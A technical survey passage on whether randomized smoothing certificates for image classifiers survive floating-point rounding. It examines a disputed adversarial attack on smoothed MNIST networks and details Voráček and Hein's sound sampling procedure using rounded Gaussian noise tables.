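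The theorem covers the calculation of the radius from k, n, α and σ, but not the sampling that produced k. For Voráček and Hein's classifier G_a, interval arithmetic would turn the unanimous vote at the image a into a radius of 3.81σ, with the last digit rounded down, and the certificate would still be false. The theorem requires a method that is sound in real arithmetic, and smoothing is sound only for votes on exact Gaussian copies of the image, but these votes came from applying F to the rounded sums x ⊕ ε.

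To extend the intervals to the sampling, one would replace each noisy pixel by an interval that contains its exact value, then show that F returns A everywhere in the resulting box. Voráček and Hein consider a rule of this kind, under which a noisy copy counts for A only if no rounding error within the allowed size could change its class. One cannot verify this for an arbitrary F by running it. For a neural network, one can bound how much the whole network magnifies a change in its input by multiplying together the bounds for each layer. For the deep networks that researchers usually smooth, this product lies between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, which is too large to be useful even for errors of 10⁻⁸.

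### Certificates that need numerical integration

Computing the standard radius takes one evaluation of Φ⁻¹. Some later methods certify larger radii by using more information about F, but they must compute integrals with no simple formula. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds an allowance for the numerical errors into its method.

Li and colleagues count the votes for A under two noise distributions around the same input. The first is the smoothing noise, a variant of the Gaussian that is denser near its centre. The second can be the same noise restricted to a ball around the input. If nearly all the votes inside the ball go to A, F rarely returns another class there, which rules out many of the worst cases in the standard proof. When F returns the right class everywhere inside a large enough ball, Li and colleagues prove a radius of at least 0.02σ√d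 for inputs with a sufficiently large number d of coordinates. The standard radius does not grow with d in this way. In practice, sampling error removes much of the gain, but the certified radii are still larger than the standard ones.

To test a candidate radius, the program has to find the F that is consistent with both vote shares and returns A least often around the shifted input. Let g and h be the densities of the two noise distributions, z a noise vector and δ a shift of the candidate length. The worst F returns A where

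g(z − δ) < λ₁g(z) + λ₂h(z).

This is the half-space from the standard proof when the noise is Gaussian and there is no last term. The program searches for the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ that reproduce both vote shares, then integrates to find the probability of A around the shifted input. If that probability exceeds 1/2, the program accepts the radius and tries a larger one.

Numerical errors come from the integrals and the search. The program sets SciPy's absolute error tolerance for integration, Δ, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and abstains if SciPy warns that it could not meet this tolerance, which never happened in the experiments. It then replaces each computed value v with v − Δ or v + Δ, whichever makes the certificate weaker. The search for each multiplier ends with a short interval, and the program uses the endpoint that gives the lower final probability. In an ordinary smoothing certificate with 100,000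 unanimous votes, subtracting Δ from p would reduce the radius by only about 0.00005σ.

This protection is weaker than the check for the standard radius. SciPy estimates its integration error by comparing two approximations of the same integral, and the estimate can be too small if the function has a narrow spike that both miss. The functions inside the integrals also come from library routines with errors of their own. A fully sound version would need proven enclosures for the integrals. The search for multipliers would not need them because, by linear programming theory, any pair of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the probability of A, and a poor pair only makes that bound lower than necessary.

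### Whether this step alone has produced a false certificate

No published false certificate is known to come from this step alone. In Voráček and Hein's one-pixel example, the radius is too large by at least 0.44, and no plausible error in `norm.ppf` is that large. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports false radii for classifiers that discard some of the noisy copies before voting, but these come from a wrong formula, which uses the share of the remaining votes in place of the probability that the theorem requires. In one example with σ = 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.191 although the answer changes at a distance of only 0.1, and more accurate arithmetic would not fix this. Jin and colleagues suggest that rounding in the radius could explain their disputed attack on smoothed networks, but in double precision the rounding errors calculated above are far too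 small to make that likely.

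## Whether trained networks have been shown to break their certificates

The false certificates in the earlier sections come from classifiers built to fail. The claim that an ordinarily trained network can fail too rests on one experiment, in which Jin and colleagues reported adversarial examples inside the certified radius for up to 21.11% of certified images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result, and the published numbers look more like the effect of chance than of rounding.

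### The attack

Jin and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, and it reached 99.95% validation accuracy. They smoothed it with σ = 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1, and attacked 2,115 images. Each certificate used α = 0.001 and either 100 or 10,000 noisy copies.

The attack first searches for a shift δ that changes the prediction of the base classifier F when no noise is added. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it computes a linear function of the image as long as the same ReLUs stay active. The program multiplies the weight matrices together, leaving out the inactive units, to find the direction in which the wrong digit's score gains fastest on the right one's. It takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the direction, and repeats until F's prediction changes or 15 minutes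 have passed.

The program then generates 1,000 variants of δ that differ only in their last digits. Each coordinate keeps its value or moves to one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. Jin and colleagues designed this step to exploit radii that are very slightly too large, such as those of linear classifiers, where the overestimate may appear only in the thirteenth decimal place.

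Finally, the smoothed classifier classifies each of the 1,000 shifted images by majority vote over as many noisy copies as the certificate used. The attack counts as a success if any shifted image is classified as the other digit and the computed length of its shift is at most the certified radius.

| Noise level σ | Successes with 100 copies | Rate | Successes with 10,000 copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
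| 1 | 5 of 2,111 | 0.24% | 1 of 2,115 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 182 of 2,066 | 8.81% | 8 of 2,113 | 0.38% |
| 5 | 273 of 1,606 | 17.00% | 54 of 2,109 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 220 of 1,042 | 21.11% | 99 of 2,066 | 4.79% |

Each total is the number of images that received a certificate. With 100 copies at σ = 7, about half of the images did not.

### One thousand votes at nearly the same point

Voráček and Hein object that a bare majority vote does not establish the smoothed classifier's answer, because the vote can be wrong by chance. They add that the attack takes many such votes and needs only one to be wrong. They give no details of their failed attempt to reproduce the result, so the failure is weak evidence by itself, but their objections can be checked against the published description.

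Suppose class A has a true probability of 0.6 at a shifted image. The smoothed classifier's answer there is A, so the image is not a counterexample. But in a vote of 100 noisy copies, A gets fewer than 50 votes about 1.7% of the time. In 1,000 independent votes, A loses about 17 on average, and the chance that it loses none is less than one in ten million.

The 1,000 variants of δ do not weaken this argument, because they are practically the same point. In single precision, each one lies within about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of δ. According to the theorem, moving an image that far can change a class probability by little more than one in a million, even at σ = 1. Unless F reads the last digits of its input, the attack repeats one vote 1,000 times and reports whether A ever lost. (This assumes that every vote uses fresh noise, which Jin and colleagues do not state explicitly.)

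| True probability of A | A loses one vote of 100 copies | A loses at least one of 1,000 votes of 100 copies | A loses at least one of 1,000 votes of 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 38% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 0.52 | 31% | almost certain | 3% |
| 0.60 | 1.7% | almost certain | practically never |
| 0.65 | 0.07% | 52% | practically never |
| 0.70 | 0.001% | 0.9% | practically never |

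Even a certificate with a comfortable margin can fail such a test. Suppose A has a true probability of 0.75 at the original image and gets 75 of 100 votes. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.597, and the certified radius is 0.25σ. By the theorem, A has a true probability of at least 0.665 everywhere within that radius, so the certificate is true. If the probability at the shifted image is 0.665, the attack still has about a one in five chance of reporting a success.

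Voráček and Hein say the attack refines its shift by repeatedly querying the smoothed classifier. In the September 2024 version of the paper, the attack refines the shift using only F and queries the smoothed classifier at the end. The objection still holds, because those 1,000 final votes are enough to produce chance successes.

The certificate does not cover changes in finite votes, which would also occur in exact arithmetic, though such changes matter in practice because users see finite votes. Votes can change even with no shift. An image with a true probability of 0.65 has a 52% chance of losing at least one of 1,000 votes. Running the same 1,000 votes on the original images would have shown how many successes chance alone produces, but Jin and colleagues report no such control.

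### What happened with more noisy copies

When the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000, the success rate at σ = 7 fell from 21.11% to 4.79%. Chance flips should become rarer with more copies, because a larger vote is closer to the true probabilities. With 100 copies, a point where A has a probability of 0.65 produces a success about half the time, but with 10,000 copies the probability has to be as low as about 0.516 to do so.

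Real violations should instead become easier to find as the sample grows. If A's true probability at a shifted image is below one half, a larger vote is more likely to show it. A larger sample also raises the maximum certified radius, from 1.50σ with 100 copies to 3.20σ with 10,000, so more shifts fall inside the radius and could count as violations.

The percentages exaggerate the fall somewhat, because the number of certified images almost doubled at σ = 7. But the number of successes there also fell, from 220 to 99, and it fell at the other three noise levels too. Most of the successes with 100 copies were therefore probably chance flips.

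The remaining 99 are harder to judge. At the larger radii, some shifts may bring A's probability very close to one half, where A can lose a vote even with 10,000 copies. Chance could explain all 99, but the published counts cannot confirm this because they record only whether A lost at least one vote, not how often or by how much. The rise in success with σ could come from either chance or rounding error, because more noise brings the votes closer to a tie and also makes floating-point addition discard more digits of the image.

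At σ = 1, sampling error in the certificates alone could also explain the attack's successes. With α = 0.001, about 2,100 certificates can include two false ones on average. The attack succeeded on five images with 100 copies and on one with 10,000.

### Whether rounding in the radius could be the cause

Jin and colleagues suggest that the program may have rounded the radius up enough to certify points beyond the correct radius. Rounding can do this for a linear classifier, whose exact answer changes abruptly at the boundary. But a smoothed classifier's class probabilities change gradually, so the vote is nearly tied at a point just beyond the correct radius.

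An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in p changes the radius by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴σ at the sample sizes used here. Take the worst case, in which A's probability reaches one half exactly at the correct radius. At the far end of the overestimate it has fallen below one half by only

0.4 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴,

where 0.4 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. The standard error of a vote share near one half is 0.5/√n, and 99.9% confidence requires a gap of about 3.09 standard errors. Detecting the violation would therefore take

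n ≈ (3.09 × 0.5 / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴))² ≈ 10²⁸

noisy copies. Even if the program had stored p in single precision, the radius error would be at most about 10⁻⁵σ, and detecting it would take roughly 10¹¹ copies. Votes of 100 or 10,000 copies cannot have detected errors of this kind.

Rounding in the noise addition can cause far larger certificate errors, as the constructed classifiers show. But it could explain these results only if a network with 100 hidden units, trained only to tell 0 from 1, relied on the last digits of noisy pixel values for many of its predictions. Jin and colleagues present no evidence of this.

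### The 2024 version of the paper

The September 2024 version still includes the experiment, with the 21.11% figure in the main text and the details in an appendix, but the abstract does not mention it. The smoothed classifier still returns the class with the most votes, with no confidence bound at the shifted image. Jin and colleagues neither cite Voráček and Hein nor answer their objections. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not study how the success rate relates to the failure probability of smoothing, and leave this to future work.

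These doubts do not apply to the rest of the paper, including the attacks on linear classifiers and on two verifiers that use a network's weights. The classifiers in those experiments are deterministic, so chance cannot explain a changed prediction.

### What would count as a counterexample

A convincing counterexample needs a statistical certificate that the smoothed classifier assigns the original image to class A, and statistical evidence that it gives a different answer for a shifted image. The distance between the two images must also be smaller than the certified radius.

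The computed distance must be a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. Floating-point arithmetic can round the length of a shift down, and adding the shift to the image introduces more rounding, so the image being classified may be slightly further away than the computed length. Jin and colleagues define a strict version of their attack that bounds the length with interval arithmetic, but they apply it only to linear classifiers. On those trained on MNIST, it reduced the highest success rate from 23.24% to 0.16%. In the smoothing experiment they used the ordinary computed length. If a violation is large, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a shift well inside the radius, as Voráček and Hein did in their one-pixel example.

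To show that a certificate is broken, a confidence bound has to show that another class is more probable than A at the shifted image. With two classes and 99.9% confidence, the other class needs at least 66 of 100 votes, or about 5,156 of 10,000.

If the attacker tests many candidates, the bound must account for all of them. Dividing the allowed error of 0.001 equally among 1,000 candidates leaves one in a million for each. The other class then needs 74 votes from 100 noise samples, or about 5,239 from 10,000. A simpler method uses the first votes only to choose the most promising candidate, then tests that candidate once with fresh noise. The standard procedure draws a second sample for the same reason.

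Such a test would have added only 1% to the computation in Jin and colleagues' attack. The attack ran the network ten million times per image, on 10,000 copies of each of 1,000 candidates. A fresh sample at the best candidate would have required another 100,000 runs.

The certificate at the original image may itself be wrong through unlucky sampling, with probability up to α. A single violation at α = 0.001 is therefore not conclusive, especially if it is the best result from a search over thousands of images. An experimenter can handle this in two ways:

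- Count the confirmed violations and compare them with the number α allows. Among 2,066 independent certificates with α = 0.001, nine or more false ones would occur through sampling luck with a probability of less than 0.001. The tests at the shifted images need a small enough error probability that they add almost no false alarms of their own.
- Certify the original image again with a much smaller α. With α = 10⁻⁹, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies still certifies 3.53σ, compared with 3.81σ at the usual setting. If the shifted image lies inside the smaller radius too, sampling luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

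F must also be the same function at both images, computed with the same precision, batch size and hardware. Otherwise the experiment may have found a difference between two implementations.

A counterexample that passes all these tests would show that some part of the standard procedure is wrong, but not which part. To narrow down the cause, the experimenter could round every noisy image to a coarse grid before giving it to F, then repeat both votes. If the contradiction disappeared, the last digits of the pixel values would be the likely cause.

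### Other evidence about trained networks

No trained network is known to have produced a counterexample of this kind. Later searches for floating-point violations in trained networks concern certificates computed from the weights, so their results do not apply directly to smoothing.

The most relevant evidence is still Voráček and Hein's comparison, where standard and sound certificates hardly differed on trained networks published by other researchers. Their sound procedure gives the network noisy images rounded to steps of 1/255, which removes the digits that the constructed classifiers use. If the trained networks had relied on those digits around the test images, the rounding should have changed the votes and therefore the radii.

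This comparison covers only the votes around the original images. A certificate also applies to every shifted image within the radius, and the last digits could in principle affect a network's output around one of those images but not around the original. A researcher could check particular shifted images by running the network on noisy copies with and without the rounding and counting how often the answers differ. But a certified ball contains far too many images to check them all, so such tests can make a hidden failure less likely but can't rule it out.

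## Sampling the rounded noisy image directly

Voráček and Hein's sound procedure uses noisy images whose pixel values are rounded to whole intensity steps. It computes the probability of each rounded value in advance and draws from those probabilities with random integers, so it never adds floating-point noise to an image. Voráček and Hein first considered two simpler repairs, whose weaknesses explain most of the design.

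### Two partial repairs

One repair mentioned above counts a noisy copy for class A only if no rounding error could change F's answer on it. Voráček and Hein considered this for two commonly smoothed networks, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their smallest bound on how much such a network can magnify an error is about 10³⁰. That would allow an error of 10⁻⁸ to change the output by 10²², so the bound is too loose to show that F's answer would stay the same.

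The other repair rounds each noisy image to a coarse grid before passing it to F. In single precision, with the grid spacing considered earlier, an error can then change a given pixel with probability around 10⁻⁶. The chance that no pixel in the image is at risk is roughly

(1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.997 for CIFAR-10, and

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 0.86 for ImageNet.

The program can find the other copies and count them as votes against A. On ImageNet, 14% of the votes then count against A even if F makes no mistakes, which limits the radius to about 1.1σ. In half precision, the probability per pixel rises to about 10⁻². Since 0.99³⁰⁷² is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, almost every CIFAR-10 copy would count against A.

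Even where the loss is acceptable, this repair covers only the addition and leaves the errors of the Gaussian sampler unbounded.

### The rounding map and its distribution

A rounded pixel has only a few thousand possible values, and the probability of each has a simple formula. A program can therefore draw the rounded value directly, without first sampling Gaussian noise.

With everything measured in intensity steps, a pixel value x is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a noise level of σ = 0.5 is 127.5 steps. The rounding map g_k sends each real number to the nearest whole number between −k and k + 255. (Here k is a margin for noise outside the normal pixel range, not a number of votes.) The procedure certifies the classifier F∘g_k, which applies g_k to every noisy pixel and then runs F on the result. If F is fixed, F∘g_k is a fixed function of the noisy image, so the theorem applies to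 it.

When ε is exact Gaussian noise, g_k(x + ε) follows the discretized normal distribution. For any whole number a strictly between −k and k + 255,

P(g_k(x + ε) = a) = Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ).

This is the Gaussian probability of the interval that rounds to a. The two end values also include the tails beyond them, so the probabilities sum to 1. The argument above does not cover the discrete Gaussian used in differential privacy, because its probabilities are slightly different and do not come from rounding an exact Gaussian.

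Voráček and Hein set k to 1,530 steps on CIFAR-10, six times the largest noise level they test, and to twice as many steps on ImageNet. A smaller k would not make a certificate false, because clipping is part of g_k and therefore part of the certified classifier. It could reduce accuracy, though, if the network received many clipped pixels and had not seen such inputs in training.

### One table for every pixel value

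The formula for P(g_k(x + ε) = a) depends on a and x only through their difference. A pixel of 100 is exactly as likely to become 130 as a pixel of 10 is to become 40. The program can therefore draw the rounded noise t once, from a distribution centred on 0, and then add x.

The clipping needs a little more care. Let m = k + 255, and suppose the table covers only noise values from −m to m, with everything beyond them assigned to the ends. The procedure returns x + t, clipped to the range from −k to k + 255. To see that this has the right distribution for every x from 0 to 255, compare it with rounding x + ε directly:

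- If the rounded noise lies between −m and m, the table holds it exactly. Since x is a whole number, rounding x + ε gives the same result as adding x to the rounded ε. (Ties have probability zero.)
- If the rounded noise is below −m, the direct result is below −k and g_k clips it to −k. The table returns −m instead, and x − m is at most 255 − m = −k, so the procedure also returns −k.
- If the rounded noise is above m, the direct result is above k + 255. The table returns m, and x + m is at least k + 255, so both again give the same end value.

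Every pixel value can therefore share one table. With k = 1,530 it covers noise values from −1,785 to 1,785, which takes 3,570 breakpoints.

### Drawing from the table

The breakpoints come from cumulative probabilities. Let

c_j = Φ((j + ½)/σ),

the probability that the rounded noise is at most j. If u were an exact uniform random number between 0 and 1, the smallest j with u < c_j would have exactly the right distribution. A program cannot draw such a u, but it can draw its first 64 binary digits as a random integer U from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. These digits place u somewhere between U/2⁶⁴ and (U + 1)/2⁶⁴, and that is nearly always enough to tell which side of every breakpoint u is on.

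The pseudocode for this step does not work as printed. In the conference version, Voráček and Hein store each breakpoint under one array index and look it up under two others. In the workshop version, they also swap the minimum and the maximum in the clipping formula, which would turn every noisy pixel into −k. A consistent version follows, with the first step done once for each σ and k.

1. For each j from −m to m − 1, compute 2⁶⁴ × c_j with enough digits to be certain of its whole-number part. Store that whole number as b_j.
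2. For each pixel of each noisy copy, draw U uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1.
3. If U equals any b_j, mark the whole copy as ambiguous.
4. Otherwise let t be the smallest j for which U < b_j, or m if there is none.
5. Add t to the pixel value x and clip the sum to the range from −k to k + 255.
6. Convert the finished whole numbers to the format that F expects and run F. An ambiguous copy counts towards the sample size n but never as a vote for A.

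Steps 3 and 4 follow from comparing U with b_j. If U is below b_j, then U + 1 is at most b_j, so u must be below c_j. If U is above b_j, then U is at least b_j + 1, which exceeds 2⁶⁴ × c_j, so u must be above c_j. u could fall on either side of c_j only if U = b_j.

Step 1 needs more than double precision. Between 1/2 and 1, double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so rounding alone could misplace b_j by as many as 1,024 draws. Voráček and Hein use the Python library SymPy, which can evaluate the integrals to any number of digits. If the computed value is too close to a whole number for the available digits to determine its whole-number part, the program can treat the draws on both sides as ambiguous.

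The tails need no special treatment. The lowest draw, U = 0, is ambiguous whenever the table has a breakpoint below probability 2⁻⁶⁴, and the highest draw is ambiguous whenever the table has one above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴. Unlike Box–Muller, the table therefore never silently removes extreme values.

Step 5 has to use integer arithmetic. The published pseudocode takes pixel values as fractions such as 200/255, makes the noise a multiple of 1/255, and adds the two. If a program did this addition in floating point, the last digits of the sum could again depend on the original pixel. In single precision, for example, 200/255 ⊖ 190/255 is 0.0392156839, while 10/255 stored directly is 0.0392156877. Both represent a noisy pixel of 10 steps, but F could give different outputs for the one that started at 200 and the one that started at 10. If the program adds whole numbers and converts only the sum to floating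 point, both pixels become the same floating-point number.

### A small table by hand

In the workshop version, Voráček and Hein give an example small enough to check with a pocket calculator. Pixels have five possible values, 0 to 4. The noise level is 4 steps, the margin k is 2, and draws have 8 bits instead of 64. The noise then runs from −6 to 6, and the clipped noisy pixel from −2 to 6. For j = −6, the cumulative probability is

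c₋₆ = Φ(−5.5/4) = Φ(−1.375) ≈ 0.0846,

and 256 × 0.0846 ≈ 21.6. The breakpoint is therefore 21. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Noise t | 256 × cumulative probability | Draws that give t | Ambiguous draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 21.6 | 0 to 20 | 21 |
| −5 | 33.4 | 22 to 32 | 33 |
| −4 | 48.8 | 34 to 47 | 48 |
| −3 | 68.1 | 49 to 67 | 68 |
| −2 | 90.6 | 69 to 89 | 90 |
| −1 | 115.3 | 91 to 114 | 115 |
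| 0 | 140.7 | 116 to 139 | 140 |
| 1 | 165.4 | 141 to 164 | 165 |
| 2 | 187.9 | 166 to 186 | 187 |
| 3 | 207.2 | 188 to 206 | 207 |
| 4 | 222.6 | 208 to 221 | 222 |
| 5 | 234.4 | 223 to 233 | 234 |
| 6 | 256 | 235 to 255 | none |

For a pixel with the value 3, a draw of 100 gives t = −1 and a noisy pixel of 2. A draw of 230 gives t = 5, and clipping reduces the sum from 8 to 6. A draw of 115 is ambiguous because it represents the whole interval from 115 to 116, and the breakpoint is at about 115.3. The noise should be −1 for roughly the first 30% of that interval and 0 for the rest, but 8 bits are too few to determine which part the draw came from.

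Voráček and Hein mark 22, 34, 49 and so on as the ambiguous draws, which are each too high by one compared with this table. They accept 21 as a certain −6, although about a third of the interval from 21 to 22 belongs to −5. With 64-bit draws, this error shifts less than 2⁻⁶⁴ of probability at each breakpoint, so it could not visibly affect a certificate. But the argument that the procedure is sound depends on the program marking the right draws.

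### Why ambiguous draws are harmless

Twelve of the 256 draws in the small table are ambiguous, or nearly 5%. That would be useless for a photograph, because almost every noisy copy would contain an ambiguous pixel. With 64 bits the share becomes tiny. Voráček and Hein allow for up to 4,080 breakpoints, which is fewer than 2¹², so one pixel is ambiguous with probability at most 2¹² / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁵². An ImageNet certificate with 100,000 noisy copies uses

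3 × 224 × 224 × 100,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰

pixel draws, which is fewer than 2³⁴. By adding the probabilities over all these draws, we find that the chance of even one ambiguous draw is at most

2³⁴ × 2⁻⁵² = 2⁻¹⁸ ≈ 0.000004.

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per copy and 3,570 breakpoints, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or one certificate in 17 million. With 32-bit draws, however, roughly one ImageNet copy in ten would be ambiguous.

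One could add 2⁻¹⁸ to the failure probability and report 0.001004 instead of 0.001, but counting ambiguous copies against A makes this unnecessary. An ideal program would draw the same first 64 digits of each u as the real one, then continue with infinitely many more, so it would sample the discretized normal distribution exactly. If a copy has no ambiguous pixel, both programs give F the same image and record the same vote. If any pixel is ambiguous, the real program records no vote for A, though the ideal one might. The real program's count for A is therefore never higher than the ideal program's.

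The Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the count, so the real program's bound, like its count, is never higher than the ideal machine's. The ideal machine's bound exceeds the true probability of A with probability at most α. The real program's bound can exceed that true probability only when the ideal machine's bound does, so its failure probability is also at most α.

Which class the ambiguous copies count against depends on the claim. To show that another class B has overtaken A at a shifted image, a researcher has to count them against B. A program could also settle an ambiguous draw by drawing another 64 bits and comparing them with the next 64 binary digits of c_j. It would then almost never have to discard a copy, but at 2⁻¹⁸ this would gain very little.

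### The constructed classifiers under the new procedure

For the one-pixel classifier F_a, Voráček and Hein now certify a radius of 0.6 at 210/255. This removes the false certificate, because the radius no longer reaches the pixel value 0, which is 0.82 away.

F_a still tests last digits as before, but every noisy pixel is now one of the same few thousand multiples of 1/255, whichever image it came from. Each of these multiples has positive probability for every starting value. A pixel's last digits depend only on which multiple it is, and some multiples fail the test, so noisy copies of 210/255 can now fail it too. A radius of 0.6 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to p ≈ 0.885, close to the 88% vote calculated earlier for a machine that adds exact Gaussian noise and rounds only once.

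M, the classifier that recognised 1,000 test images by their last digits, also no longer gets false certificates. Voráček and Hein report that the certified balls no longer contain the adversarial examples from their recipe. This is because M can no longer recognise the 1,000 images. If only 1% of the possible noisy values failed the test at each pixel, a noisy copy would pass all 3,072 tests with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. M then falls back on its rule for unlisted images, which checks only whether the first pixel exceeds 127/255. Under that rule, the smoothed answer changes when the first pixel crosses 0.5, so the certified radius for an ordinary photograph is at most about 0.5. The recipe's shift of 0.97 is well outside that radius.

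This defence does not require knowing how F_a or M works, whereas an auditor would need to know that to spot-check for a particular trick. It holds for any fixed F, even if the vendor knows the sound procedure and designs F to defeat it.

### Inputs that are not on a grid

The shared table works only if x is a whole number of steps, and sensor readings, audio samples and preprocessed images often aren't. Adding noise to a value of 100.3 steps gives different rounding probabilities from adding it to a value of 100, and shifting one set of probabilities by a whole number of steps never produces the other.

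Even when both grids are regular, a mismatch between them can add computation. Suppose the images use multiples of 1/255 but the rounding map uses multiples of 1/256. Because 255 and 256 have no common factor, nearly every pixel value sits at a different position relative to the cells around it. Voráček and Hein calculate that the program would then need 256 times as many integrals. They recommend rounding to the grid the images already use, although any grid would give a valid certificate.

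Voráček and Hein offer two methods for real-valued inputs. The first computes a separate table for every coordinate of every input. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the program again samples the exact distribution of g_k(x + ε). But at k = 1,530, each input the size of a CIFAR-10 image would need its own set of about ten million breakpoints. A coarser rounding map needs fewer. With only two levels, each coordinate needs a single breakpoint, but the input to F then shows only whether each noisy value was high or low. Voráček and Hein note that Levine and Feizi had already used two levels, for certificates with a different measure of distance.

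The second method moves the input onto a grid before certifying it. Let x′ be the grid point nearest to x, and suppose the procedure certifies a radius r around x′. Any point closer to x than r − ‖x − x′‖ is closer than r to x′, by the triangle inequality. The program can therefore report

r − ‖x − x′‖

as the radius around x, as long as this is positive. It should round the computed distance up, so that floating-point error cannot make the result too large.

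The cost depends on the grid spacing and the number of coordinates. With a spacing of 1/1000, each coordinate moves by at most 1/2000, so for d = 3,072 the distance is at most

√3072 / 2000 ≈ 0.028.

Voráček and Hein print 0.055 for this example, apparently by mistake, since their own formula gives 0.028. The distance would be 0.055 if each coordinate could move by a full grid step. If the values fall at random positions between grid points, the typical distance is about √(3072/12)/1000 = 0.016. A certificate of 0.64 at x′ would therefore become about 0.62 at x, or 0.61 in the worst case.

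Moving to x′ may also change the vote, but by the theorem, the radius supported by the true probability of A at x′ is at most ‖x − x′‖ smaller than the one at x. The total loss compared with certifying x directly is therefore at most twice that distance, or 0.055 in the example, apart from sampling error. An input the size of an ImageNet photograph could move by 0.19 on the same grid. A grid ten times finer reduces that to 0.019 but needs a table about forty times as large as the one for 8-bit images.

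Suppose a deployed classifier also rounds each input y to a grid point y′ and takes its votes around y′. The certificate around x′ covers this vote only if y′ lies within r of x′, and y′ may be up to 0.028 further from x′ than y is. The classifier's guaranteed radius around x is therefore r − ‖x − x′‖ − 0.028. Subtracting 0.028 is unnecessary for 8-bit images, because an altered 8-bit image is already on the grid.

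Voráček and Hein expect that a better method could combine these two with rejection sampling, which draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow the desired distribution. They leave this to future work.

### What the procedure still assumes

In the abstract of their conference paper, Voráček and Hein say they assume only access to a fair coin. Sixty-four independent tosses of that coin give one uniform draw U. In practice the bits come from a pseudo-random generator, and for their timing measurements Voráček and Hein assumed that PyTorch's `randint` returns independent uniform integers.

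Sampling assumes only a fair coin, but the certificate also needs F to be fixed. The sound procedure gives F identical numbers whenever the same rounded image occurs, but the network may still return different answers for those numbers if the batch size or processor changes. The corrections for that problem, such as subtracting the rate at which two implementations disagree, work here without change.

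The last lines of the pseudocode, which compute p and σΦ⁻¹(p), are the same as in the standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Programs normally use ordinary library routines for both computations. In double precision the error is far too small to matter much, but a procedure described as sound on a real machine should also check these two numbers, for example with the interval method described above.

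The certificate covers F∘g_k, not F alone. If a company certifies its network with the table but answers customers' requests by adding ordinary floating-point noise, the certificate does not cover the deployed system. For example, the smoothed classifier built from F_a gives different vote shares with and without g_k. To be covered, the deployed system must draw its noisy images from the same table, with the same σ and k, and pass them to F in the same number format.

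### Reusing the same noise for every image

Drawing from the table takes longer than calling a library's Gaussian routine, so Voráček and Hein draw one set of noise vectors and use it for the whole test set. The program processes every test image with one batch of noise before drawing the next, so it never has to store all the noise at once. The same noise can be reused across images because, by the shift property, the noise t does not depend on the pixel value it is added to.

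Each certificate is still valid on its own. For any one image, the noise vectors are independent and have the right distribution, which is all the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. The bound for that image is therefore too high with probability at most α, even if the program reuses the same noise for other images. The expected number of failures also stays the same, because expectations add even when the events are dependent.

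Sharing noise across images changes how the failures cluster. With fresh noise for every image and a failure probability of exactly 0.001 each, 10,000 certificates would include at least one failure in nearly every run, and usually between about 4 and 17. With shared noise, a sample that is unlucky for one image may be unlucky for similar images too. In the most extreme case, all the images behave identically, so 999 runs out of 1,000 contain no failures and the remaining run contains 10,000. Real test sets should lie between these extremes.

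Voráček and Hein note that the literature does not require failures on different images to be independent. This is reasonable for a published table of certified accuracy, but a researcher who counts confirmed violations and asks whether luck could explain them needs to take more care. If 2,000 certificates share their noise, one unlucky sample could in principle account for every violation, so the researcher cannot use a formula for independent failures and should certify the suspicious images again with fresh noise.

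A regulator may also want a guarantee that every certificate in a set is true. Dividing α by the number of images provides this, whether or not the failures are independent. For 10,000 images and a total failure probability of 0.001, each certificate needs α = 10⁻⁷. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies then certifies a radius of 3.60σ instead of 3.81σ.

The noise must also be independent of F. If a team certifies ten candidate networks with the same noise vectors and publishes the one with the largest radii, the selection favours networks that happened to do well on that noise. The probability that the chosen network's bound for a given image is too high can then reach 10α. Drawing new noise after choosing the network brings the limit back to α.

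A similar mistake can happen within a single certificate if the sample used to choose the candidate class overlaps with the one used to count its votes. In the workshop pseudocode, Voráček and Hein number the stored noise vectors from 1 and restart at 1 for the second sample, so a program that followed it literally would use the first 100 vectors for both. With two classes, this could in principle raise the failure probability to as much as 2α, although 100 shared vectors among 100,000 would rarely make a difference. A program can avoid the problem by drawing 100,100 vectors and using the first 100 only to choose the class and the rest only to count votes.

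## Integer-only and deterministic smoothing

Voráček and Hein's sound procedure draws noise from a rounded Gaussian, and its certificates still have a failure probability. Two methods from 2021 avoid floating-point Gaussian noise in other ways. One adds integer noise from a different distribution, so smoothing can run on chips without floating-point hardware. The other replaces random noise with a fixed list of cases and runs the network on each one.

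### The discrete Gaussian

In *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, Canonne, Kamath and Steinke study a distribution on the whole numbers with

P(N = n) = exp(−n²/(2σ²)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−m²/(2σ²)) over all whole numbers m. It takes the height of the bell curve at each whole number and rescales the heights to add up to 1. The discretized normal distribution instead takes the area under the curve over the interval that rounds to n. With σ equal to one step, three values already show the difference:

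| Noise value | Discrete Gaussian | Discretized normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3989 | 0.3829 |
| 1 | 0.2420 | 0.2417 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0606 |

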